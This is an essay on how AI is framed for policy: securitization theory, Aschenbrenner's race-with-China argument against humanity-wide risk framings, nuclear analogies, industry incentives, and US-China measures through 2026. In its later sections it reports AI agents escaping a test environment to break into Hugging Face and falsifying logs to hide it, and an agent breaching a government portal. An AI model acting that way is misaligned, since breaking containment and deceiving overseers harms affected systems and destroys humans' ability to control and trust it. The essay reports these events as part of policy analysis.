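*Against Aschenbrenner* gives the example of a coal power station that kills ten people a year across the border through air pollution. Nobody would expect the neighbouring country to bomb it. But if a missile from the same place killed five people, bombing the launch site would be a serious option. The number of deaths therefore doesn't determine what counts as a security matter. Ole Wæver, one of the founders of securitization theory, calls "securityness" a quality "not of threats but of their handling" (quoted in E-International Relations'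 *Conceptualizing Security*).

The speaker also has to say what is under threat and what threatens it. Aschenbrenner mainly describes a threat to the free world from China, while supporters of a ban describe a threat to humanity from superintelligence itself.

*‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of research on securitization theory, finds that scholars have struggled most with the audience. A speaker may face several audiences, including the public, political elites, officials and scientists, which may disagree. Tony Blair failed to win over the British public before the 2003 invasion of Iraq but got the vote he needed in Parliament. Scholars also lack a settled test for when an audience has accepted a claim. Some look for a change in policy, but the size of such changes varies.

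American officials have reacted differently to arguments like Aschenbrenner's. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. But Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer. Someone can therefore accept the language of a race without accepting the forecast meant to justify it.

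### Securing the nation or securing humanity

The political scientist Nathan Sears used the theory to explain why states so rarely take extraordinary action against threats to everyone. In his 2023 dissertation, summarised on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he argues that the great powers must speak and act for humanity together because no world government can. Their leaders hear two competing accounts of the danger. *Humanity securitisation* presents it as a threat to the whole species, which means rivals should restrain themselves. In *national securitisation*, the threat comes from another country, so each state should build up its own power.

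Sears thinks three conditions determine which story wins: the stability of the balance of power, the influence and aims of the domestic groups behind each story, and what leaders believe about the threats. When these favour the national story, fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the shared danger. He studied efforts to control atomic energy from 1942 to 1946 (which ended with the Baruch Plan), the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014.

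It is less clear that the story causes the failure. An unstable balance of power could produce both the nationalist language and the refusal to cooperate. If so, changing the language would do little. It is hard to separate the two explanations with only three cases, especially when one of the cases is still unfolding.

Researchers also disagree about how often humanity securitisation has worked. *Against Aschenbrenner* lists the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons as at least partial successes, but Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, say that no attempt has succeeded for nuclear weapons or climate change. Biological weapons are a flawed example of success, since the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing the convention. The ozone hole is a much stronger example, but no great power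 lost its position by giving up the chemicals in aerosol cans and refrigerators. If Aschenbrenner is right about superintelligence, giving it up would be a far larger sacrifice.

*Against Aschenbrenner* applies Sears's distinction to *Situational Awareness* partly by counting words. Aschenbrenner mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Of his seven uses of "existential", three refer to a race with China and only one clearly refers to the danger AGI poses to humanity. The critic concludes that Aschenbrenner treats China as the main threat, and that this framing rules out a moratorium or a joint international project before anyone has examined them.

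The word counts show what he emphasizes, but he also devotes a chapter to controlling superintelligence and warns that failure "could easily be catastrophic". A person can fear for humanity and still think an American project is the best protection. To show that he is wrong, a critic needs evidence beyond word counts that racing makes a catastrophe more likely.

The same critic suggests that AGI might be so expensive that it would take much longer without a government emergency programme, in which case Aschenbrenner would be giving up time the world could otherwise have. That was a reasonable argument in 2024, but private investors have since supplied hundreds of billions of dollars without such a programme.

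*Against Aschenbrenner* points out that governments manage most technologies without treating them as matters of survival. Safety tests, technical standards and company commitments belong to ordinary politics, where people can weigh benefits and drawbacks and change their minds. Declaring an emergency, even on behalf of humanity, can make both harder.

### How the essay narrows the choice

In his introduction, Aschenbrenner writes that the AGI race has begun. He predicts "an all-out race with the CCP" if "we're lucky" and an all-out war if not. A reader who accepts this has ruled out a negotiated slowdown long before the essay presents its evidence about China and treaties.

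He also sets deadlines. Axios quotes his warning that America's failure to protect its research would be "irreversible soon", because key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. This gave readers in 2024 a reason to act before anyone could check the prediction. The period ended in June 2026, but it is hard to tell whether he was right, because careful theft leaves few traces and Chinese laboratories also make their own discoveries.

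*Situational Awareness* also supports its argument by describing a small circle of people who see what is coming. In *Parting Thoughts*, Aschenbrenner says that "the smartest people in the space" have converged on AGI realism. He accuses mainstream commentators of "willful blindness" and says that many people can't contemplate what he describes. This makes disagreement look like a failure to see, so readers may be reluctant to disagree.

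Insiders know things that outsiders don't, such as how large the next training run will be, and this is a good reason to take their forecasts of AI progress seriously. But two of the three tenets of AGI realism, that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that America must lead, are about international politics, and building language models doesn't make someone an expert on the Politburo or arms control.

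In the conclusion of *Situational Awareness*, the only alternatives Aschenbrenner mentions to AGI realism are doomers who claim 99% odds of doom and accelerationists who deny the risks, and both are easy to reject. AGI realism is a sensible position between them, but so is Kokotajlo's verified slowdown. *Against Aschenbrenner* adds that his reasoning is circular, since he rejects a pause because America must lead, and argues that America must lead partly because a pause isn't an option. This criticism is fair to the conclusion but a little unfair to the whole essay, because he argues in an earlier chapter that a treaty would be too easy to break.

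He also admits that he has "almost certainly" got important parts of the story wrong. The admission would matter more if he said which parts, and which of his recommendations depend on them.

### The same test for warnings of extinction

The way someone describes a threat doesn't determine whether it is real. Aschenbrenner opens his conclusion with the physicist James Chadwick, who realised in 1941 that an atomic bomb was inevitable, had nobody to talk to about it, and took sleeping pills every night for the next 28 years. Chadwick knew a secret, felt that time was short, and was right. President George W. Bush also spoke urgently and cited secret intelligence when he persuaded most Americans that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, but he was wrong.

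If people warn of real and imaginary dangers in the same tone, a listener can't use the tone to tell them apart. Securitisation theory can't help her do this either, since it explains how claims gain acceptance and doesn't assess whether they are true. It is still useful for noticing skipped steps in an argument.

People who warn of human extinction skip some of the same steps. They are often a small group of experts who say there are only a few years to act, and they sometimes present only one solution. In a 2023 open letter, the heads of the leading AI companies compared the risk of extinction from AI to nuclear war. Coral says in *We Need a Human Genome Project for Artificial Intelligence* that the letter made headlines without steering policy in a helpful direction. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, distrusts the excitement about AGI because people use "AGI"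 to mean anything from automating valuable office work to creating a new form of life.

Supporters of a ban may say that proof of the danger would arrive too late. Aschenbrenner says the same about proof of China's intentions. Both could be right, because some dangers leave no chance to correct a mistake. But the same argument applies to any large enough danger, so it can't show which of the two deserves priority. Deciding that requires comparing how likely each danger is and what it would take to guard against it.

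Protecting humanity can also require extraordinary measures. MIRI's draft treaty would forbid some kinds of research and have governments question scientists. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) credits Sears with one of the first systematic attempts to connect security with existential risk, but its subtitle raises the question of whether the result would be "safeguarding humanity or globalising power". Protecting humanity as a whole requires someone to speak on its behalf, and most people would have no way to vote that person out.

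The two kinds of security also overlap. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, points out that a national security policy defeats its own purpose if it leads to the collapse of civilisation. Even an official who cares only about American lives therefore has a strong reason to care about extinction, although she may disagree about how likely it is.

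### What each analogy assumes

Historical analogies save time because listeners already know how the earlier events turned out. But the analogies may also lead them to accept claims about AI that nobody has shown to be true.

| Analogy | Usual purpose | What it assumes about AI | What fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard and the Manhattan Project | To justify a national crash programme | A rival is close behind, and whoever builds the weapon will control it | Germany had decided against a crash programme by mid-1942 |
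| Covid in early 2020 | To justify acting before most people are worried | The curve will keep rising | In 1976 the United States vaccinated over 40 million people against a swine flu that never spread |
| The space race | To justify public spending on coming first | There is one finish line, and crossing it is safe | The Soviet Union lost the race to the Moon and remained a superpower |
| CERN | To justify a joint laboratory | Members want knowledge more than an advantage over each other | An advanced model has commercial and military uses, unlike a new particle |
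| The Human Genome Project | To justify public funding and open results | The project has a clear end, and publishing the results is safe | It turned into a race with a private company, Celera |

The Covid analogy is better in one respect than its row in the table suggests, because AI capabilities have kept rising since Aschenbrenner used it. But it doesn't favour either the national or the international framing. Covid was a danger that countries shared, and they responded both by exchanging research and by competing for vaccines.

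The atomic bomb has been the most influential analogy in the debate. Aschenbrenner thinks the few hundred people who see what is coming may go down in history like Leo Szilard, Robert Oppenheimer and Edward Teller. According to Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, a Russian summary of an article in the magazine of that name, Amodei has also compared himself to Szilard and recommends a history of the bomb to his employees.

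Szilard, Oppenheimer and Teller all had situational awareness, but they are a poor guide to policy because they disagreed about what to do. Szilard wrote the 1939 letter that persuaded President Roosevelt to look into a bomb, and in 1945 he organised a petition to restrain its use. Oppenheimer ran the laboratory that built the bomb, then supported international control and opposed a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, which Teller pushed for.

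The race that frightened Szilard also turned out to be one-sided. According to a 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Hitler decided against an all-out effort in June 1942 because his advisers expected a bomb to take three to four years and Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. The American programme had begun in earnest only six months earlier, so the fear was reasonable at first, but the programme continued after the fear was no longer accurate. Einstein later called signing Szilard's letter his biggest regret.

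Opponents of a race use the same history. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* concludes from it that scientists have great influence over what gets built and a duty to use it. Advocates of AI regulation look to postwar nuclear policy. Altman often cites the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model, and Maness's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026) proposes applying the lessons of that policy to controlling AI and keeping humans accountable for it.

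In War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (September 2026), Gibbons finds the comparison useful as a warning against giving one person too much power. An American president can order a nuclear strike alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that others might use to cause enormous harm. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an illegal order, while company heads answer mainly to investors.

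Her second comparison concerns *surety*, the Pentagon's word for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. Governments work hard to prevent such weapons from being stolen or fired by accident, whereas AI companies make money by getting as many people as possible to use their products. She treats the attack on Hugging Face as a failure of surety, because OpenAI's agents should never have been able to leave their test environment. She wants stricter containment, delays before companies release more capable models, and tight limits on AI that improves itself.

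Gibbons's argument fits the regulation she recommends well. But if the most advanced models need the protection that nuclear weapons get, a guarded government site seems more reasonable. Aschenbrenner makes nearly the same two points about command and security in his case for The Project. A reader can therefore accept Gibbons's criticism of the analogy and still reach a conclusion closer to Aschenbrenner's than to hers.

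Other differences weaken the case for a new Manhattan Project. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, notes that the people, money and intellectual property behind AI are mostly private, so governments have already lost the chance to monopolise it. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and even a crude weapon changes how other countries treat its owner, while AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves. That seems right for today's models, but it assumes that no sudden jump to superintelligence is coming, which Aschenbrenner disputes.

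CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* argues that nuclear winter is a better analogy for AI than nuclear war, because AI disrupts systems such as news and elections in complex and uncertain ways. Coral prefers the Human Genome Project and calls the nuclear comparison counter-productive. These analogies also affect which policies seem sensible. Nobody can win a nuclear winter, and sharing results openly, as the Human Genome Project did, would make little sense if the results could help someone build a weapon.

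### Who gains from the race story

American companies have used competition with China to argue against regulation since at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition would make the United States fall behind. The AI Now Institute found the same argument in campaigns against a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust bills in 2022 and an AI accountability bill. In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI".

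Transformer's investigation follows the argument into requests for public money and favourable rules:

- Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 to tell President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale had won a $249 million defence contract in 2022.
- OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, and cited competition with it in support of every proposal, including weaker copyright limits on training data.
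- Leading the Future, a political fund launched by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised over $100 million to back friendly candidates and oppose policies that might help China gain "global AI superiority".

Anthropic and Nvidia both appeal to the American national interest to support different policies, and each policy would broadly help the company's own business. Anthropic says competition with China requires tighter controls on chip exports, which would also hold back its Chinese competitors. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world".

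Aschenbrenner also had a financial interest. He introduced the essay on his website in an investor's terms, writing "Virtually nobody is pricing in what's coming in AI," and The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that he launched his fund alongside the essay. The fund invested mainly in chips, energy and data centres, which he wanted the country to spend trillions of dollars on. But his investments also suggest that he believed his forecast, since he stood to lose a great deal if it was wrong.

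People who warn about AI risk have incentives too, because their organisations get donations and their research gets attention when the danger seems large. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, funded RAND, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. Several people from these circles helped design President Biden's chip export controls. The foundation also gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. Transformer discloses that the foundation is its main funder, so the same donor has supported both some of the people who promoted a race with China and an outlet that criticises the idea.

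### Motives and evidence

Someone with a motive to make a claim may still be right, so the motive makes the claim weaker evidence but doesn't make it evidence of the opposite. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that China is racing for superintelligence. A contractor who profits from the idea would say China is racing 95% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false. After hearing him, she should raise her estimate only to about 54%. If she instead heard it from someone who would lose money by saying it, and who would say it 60% of the time if it were true and 10% if it were false, she should raise her estimate to about 86%.

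The numbers are invented, but they show why it is reasonable to give more weight to people who speak against their own interests. Some AI company employees have resigned to warn the public, giving up pay and influence. This is good evidence that they are sincere, though they could still be mistaken.

In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that it was just a sales pitch. Altman's interest in the money was a reason to investigate, but the best reason to doubt his claim, as with any claim, was the lack of evidence for it.

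Krishnan's statement that imminent AGI has been "proven wrong" should be judged the same way. He used to be a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has an interest in light regulation, and people who expect AGI soon are more likely to want strict rules. His former job doesn't make him wrong either, but his claim fails, mainly because the forecast isn't due yet and so nobody could have disproved it.

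### Whether framing changes opinion

Descriptions of AI matter for policy only if they affect what people support, and critics of the race framing offer little direct evidence that they do. Sears used historical cases, *Against Aschenbrenner* relies on Sears's work and a close reading of one essay, and Transformer relies on public records and interviews. None of them reports an experiment comparing a race framing with a risk framing.

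Ordinary polls can't show how these framings affect public opinion. The Common Dreams article says that three-quarters of Americans fear the country is heading for a precipice on AI, but that figure measures worry, not what caused it. To test the effect of framing, researchers would need to randomly assign people to read about a race with China, a danger to everyone, or neither, and then ask them all about the same policies. They would need about 1,600 people in each group to reliably detect a shift from 50% to 55% support. They would also have to check whether any effect lasted, since people outside a survey hear both framings many times.

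Even a clear result might be of little help in predicting whether a government would start a national project or sign a treaty. A few hundred officials, legislators and advisers would have more influence over either decision than the general public, and they are much harder to recruit for an experiment. They also hear from intelligence agencies, lobbyists and their own experts, so one article might affect them less. Or they might respond mainly to what they think voters and rival governments believe.

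## What governments have done with the arguments

By early December 2026, American officials had adopted much of the language of a race for superintelligence but had built very little of the national project that Aschenbrenner expected to follow. They had also begun to borrow from the international framing, and sometimes acted on both framings on the same day. On 19 November, a rule took effect limiting how many American chips Chinese companies can rent abroad. That day, President Trump also met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, where by Trump's account they agreed on joint guardrails for AI.

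### Aschenbrenner's predictions for Washington

In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the mood in Washington would turn sombre around 2026/27, and that officials and members of Congress would begin to ask whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. He expected some form of government project to exist by 2027/28.

Parts of the US government are worried about advanced AI. American intelligence agencies have sought a bigger role in evaluating advanced models, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI*. That fits Aschenbrenner's expectation that the national security agencies would get involved. Trump sounds more optimistic. In Shenzhen he called the technology "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements", VOA reported.

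Aschenbrenner also expected fear to produce demands for a state project, but he has been less accurate on this. The politicians who sound most frightened in 2026, such as Senator Sanders, want a ban instead. People may want America to build superintelligence first if they fear China having it, but they have no reason to if they fear superintelligence itself.

The date Aschenbrenner predicted for a government AI project hasn't arrived yet. The leading laboratories are still separate, competing companies, but he expected the government to move slowly at first and then suddenly, so the lack of a project in 2026 doesn't refute him.

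### Directing AI from Washington

The closest thing to an official endorsement of The Project came in November 2024, less than six months after the essay, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a Manhattan Project-like programme for AGI. The commission also wanted long-term contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for the Pentagon to give AI equipment the highest priority for scarce industrial supplies.

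Its case depended on China racing towards AGI too, and Garrison Lovely's complaint that it gave no evidence for this seems fair. When one commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, he only repeated the claim. Congress did not set up the programme.

In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which proposes more than 90 federal actions. Some, such as faster permits for data centres, would help anyone who wanted to build superintelligence. But the plan sets no goal of building AGI, and it encourages companies to release open models, which is nearly the opposite of moving the best researchers to a guarded site. The administration wants the rest of the world to run on American AI. That makes sense in Sullivan and Feldman's World Seven, where breakthroughs are easy to copy, but less so in the world Aschenbrenner describes. The plan also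 borrows from people who worry about controlling AI, calling for research into how AI systems work and for federal tests of the national security risks of frontier models.

The same month, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. This resembles the defence-contractor relationship that Aschenbrenner predicted, but on a tiny scale. Together the contracts are worth at most $800 million, under 0.3% of what private investors put into American AI companies that year.

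In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an executive order that called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", the most famous analogy in the debate. The Department of Energy, which runs the laboratories that grew out of the original project, is to connect its supercomputers and scientific data to AI models. The mission aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade, in fields such as fusion and new materials. The programme would make sense even if superintelligence never arrived.

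Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). Its three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael of the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, while former AI adviser David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes the force's reported charter.

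The group has 120 days to report on the risks of AI, standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the costs of excessive regulation. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high," according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026).

Trump has asked the group what role the government should play, so it could recommend something like The Project, but its membership makes this unlikely. Michael has said he hopes the government won't take stakes in AI companies, and Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, as Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* notes. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the group lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress.

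| Measure | What it shares with The Project | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's recommendation, 2024 | A government-funded race to AGI | Merged laboratories, a secure site, and approval from Congress |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | The language of a race, and faster construction of data centres | A goal of building AGI, and secrecy |
| Genesis Mission, 2025 | Federal laboratories and supercomputers | Control over the companies at the frontier |
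| Super Intelligence Force, 2026 | Senior security officials in charge | Researchers and computers of its own |

The force's name is not evidence that officials expect superintelligence, because five days earlier Trump had ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" in most of their documents, STL.News reports.

### Keeping chips from China

The United States has done far more to keep chips from China than to direct its own AI laboratories. The Biden administration first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the controls a year later. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited the number of chips most countries could buy.

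The Trump administration declined to enforce that rule, and in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. The H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there had been few orders because China was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

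A Chinese company that couldn't buy better chips could often rent them in another country. In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule that closed much of this gap and applies to data centres anywhere in the world (BIS, 2026). Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will give a company based in China, or in another country under an American arms embargo, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). TechCrunch estimates that this is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips (cited in The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026).

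At the speed assumed earlier for hidden clusters, 750 H100s would take about 39 days to reach 10^24 operations, the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty, and over a century to reach 10^27. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough chips to serve some customers or train a modest model, but not nearly enough to compete at the frontier. The chip limit applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres, so a company might rent 700 chips in each of several unconnected places, though training one model across them would be much harder.

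The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because American officials think smugglers may divert chips from there to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report their shipments. Exporters must find out who ultimately owns a data centre's customers. If the data centre refuses to disclose this, the law presumes that the exporter knows about a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Operators that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

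How strict this is will depend partly on licensing officials, because BIS will review applications case by case (Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026)). The legal basis may also be shaky. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised that its regulations didn't cover providing computing power as a service, and had supported a bill to extend its authority. A data-centre company could argue that BIS wouldn't have supported the bill if it already had that authority.

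China objected at once. Its foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026), and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Both ministries claimed the rule went against what Trump and Xi had agreed. United Daily News reported that the commerce ministry was still objecting on 1 December, when it also condemned American sanctions on a Chinese AI start-up accused of stealing trade secrets.

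Chip controls come from the national framing, since they protect an American lead by slowing China. But inspectors checking a treaty would want many of the same records needed to enforce the controls, such as who rents which chips and how many. Salib would use the threat of such controls to get China to accept slower AI development in both countries. The administration has not publicly offered China this trade, so China is subject to the controls without getting any limit on American laboratories in return.

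### The same forecast as a reason to slow down

Support for restraint grew after July 2026, when nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise. The agents falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

Two months after the attack, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic promised to take the first step on its own, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026). A public letter has a similar title,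 "Pacing the Frontier".

Amodei gave quite different advice in 2024. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, and his entente strategy called for democracies to scale up quickly. In the 2026 essay, he wrote that AI self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry", and he wanted the same companies to hold back. He expected powerful AI soon both times, so the forecast alone can't explain why his advice changed.

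The evidence of danger had grown in the meantime, which is a good reason to change one's mind. But his company's position had also improved. By September 2026 Anthropic had one of the best models in the world, and a leading company loses less from a shared slowdown than one that is trying to catch up. Competitors may therefore doubt his motives, though his promise to let in outside evaluators does place a real burden on Anthropic. He still wants democracies to stay well ahead of autocracies, which was part of the old strategy.

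Alexandr Wang, who once bought a newspaper advertisement urging Trump to win the AI war, has also changed his emphasis. On 22 November 2026, as Meta's chief AI officer, he published the essay "Superintelligence is Arriving". He found it hard to imagine people staying in control of a system a thousand times smarter than they are, and urged AI researchers to leave their "default path", VOA reported. He didn't call for a pause, but Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, used his essay to ask Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, which she said couldn't wait until 2027.

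Trump had already rejected the idea in late September, when he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and he later vowed never to stifle AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, September 2026). After Shenzhen he said he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but not if it destroyed trillions of dollars of value (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026).

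Trump signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, outside audits and regular discussions of safety standards. This is fairly close to Amodei's first proposal, because outsiders would examine what the companies do. The accord leaves out his second proposal, coordinating the pace of development, which is the one that would slow it. The accord has no legal force, though NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026) quotes Trump calling it "morally binding".

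### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments agreed in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI. Their officials had already met once about the subject, in Geneva in May 2024, when Biden was president. The first round took place in September during trade talks in the United States, China's commerce ministry said at a briefing reported by Securities Times. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it, United Daily News reported. Days later, during Xi's visit to Washington, the governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents.

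Their accounts agree on most of the substance. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two September texts, and Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) compares what each side reported after Shenzhen.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
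| Next round | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Human control, as discussed in Shenzhen | People take part in any military decision that AI makes, and AI doesn't act alone in major military operations | Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control |

The White House said that the United States and China had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese text uses the term "AI".

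More seriously, neither government has said what counts as an incident or what it would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other systems in either country without permission. He thinks both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. The Super Intelligence Force is only now considering whether American laboratories should have a legal duty to report breaches. Until they have that duty, Washington might learn of an incident too late to warn Beijing.

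The channel could be valuable if an accident looked like an attack. Suppose an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power grid. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how Washington would convince Beijing that it hadn't ordered the break-in. A phone call might not be enough, because a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. Washington would have to back up its denial with evidence such as the company's logs, which could reveal secrets about the model.

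Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding on military AI in a television interview on 20 November. VOA reports that neither government put it in a written statement after the talks. Neither has explained how it would work or how anyone would check it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Bessent's wording also leaves its scope unclear. He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that AI shouldn't be autonomous for "major military actions". The first phrase would cover a small drone choosing its target, but the second might not.

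In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put this in writing. The later Shenzhen understanding covers more weapons but is less definite, and it hasn't stopped either military from adopting AI. Frudd notes that Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September.

Bessent sees no conflict between the talks and the race. He told CNBC that the United States "must stay ahead", and that keeping people involved in military operations has nothing to do with competition. His view is plausible because the talks haven't covered the subjects on which the two framings conflict. They include no limits on training, chips or research, and nothing about building superintelligence. They are close to the modest dialogue that Sinocism proposed, and far from Kokotajlo's plan or MIRI's treaty.

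Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He also thinks Trump's confidence in America's lead makes it easier for him to allow the talks, according to The Straits Times. If so, a lead can help diplomacy begin. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes deeper cooperation harder (VOA).

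Before Shenzhen, Bessent said he hoped to set up the incident channel and exchange methods for testing advanced models. United Daily News reported that officials would hold the next round on 27 November. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. It isn't clear from public reports whether the meeting took place.

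*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and that the tariff truce between their countries runs out on 10 January 2027. The chip rule could easily become part of the trade negotiations. The two militaries also discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and the two governments plan to draw up an action plan on strategic stability, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Neither the talks nor the plan is specifically about AI, but officers who already know whom to call would be useful if an AI system caused a crisis at sea.

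The United States and China have both been recruiting partners. Pax Silica, the American-led group behind November's supply chain declaration, has grown to 26 signatories, and China's World AI Cooperation Organisation has 37 members, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*. Kazakhstan belongs to both. Pax Silica's declaration isn't binding, and Australia and Singapore discussed AI cooperation with China within days of signing it.

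### How much the essays had to do with it

Some powerful people, or people close to them, have read these arguments. Ivanka Trump recommended *Situational Awareness* on social media in September 2024. Vance told the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which a race with China leads to disaster. But he worried that if America paused and China didn't, Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. He had read a warning against racing and still drew the same conclusion as people who favor racing, so what a politician has read doesn't reliably explain his policy.

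The commission's proposal closely resembles The Project and came a few months after it, which suggests influence. But people had been comparing AI to the Manhattan Project for years, as Altman did in 2017. Helberg's career shows more clearly how the national framing reached policy. He was the commissioner who said China was racing towards AGI, and he later became an under secretary of state and launched Pax Silica in December 2025. This doesn't show that he got the framing from Aschenbrenner.

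Dates can rule out some explanations. The first chip controls came 20 months before Aschenbrenner's essay, so it can't have caused them. In May 2026, Trump and Xi's governments agreed to talk about AI. This was before the attack on Hugging Face and Amodei's call for a slower pace, so neither can explain why the talks began. Both may have influenced the September decision to set up an incident channel, and the kinds of incident that experts now discuss are very similar to the attack.

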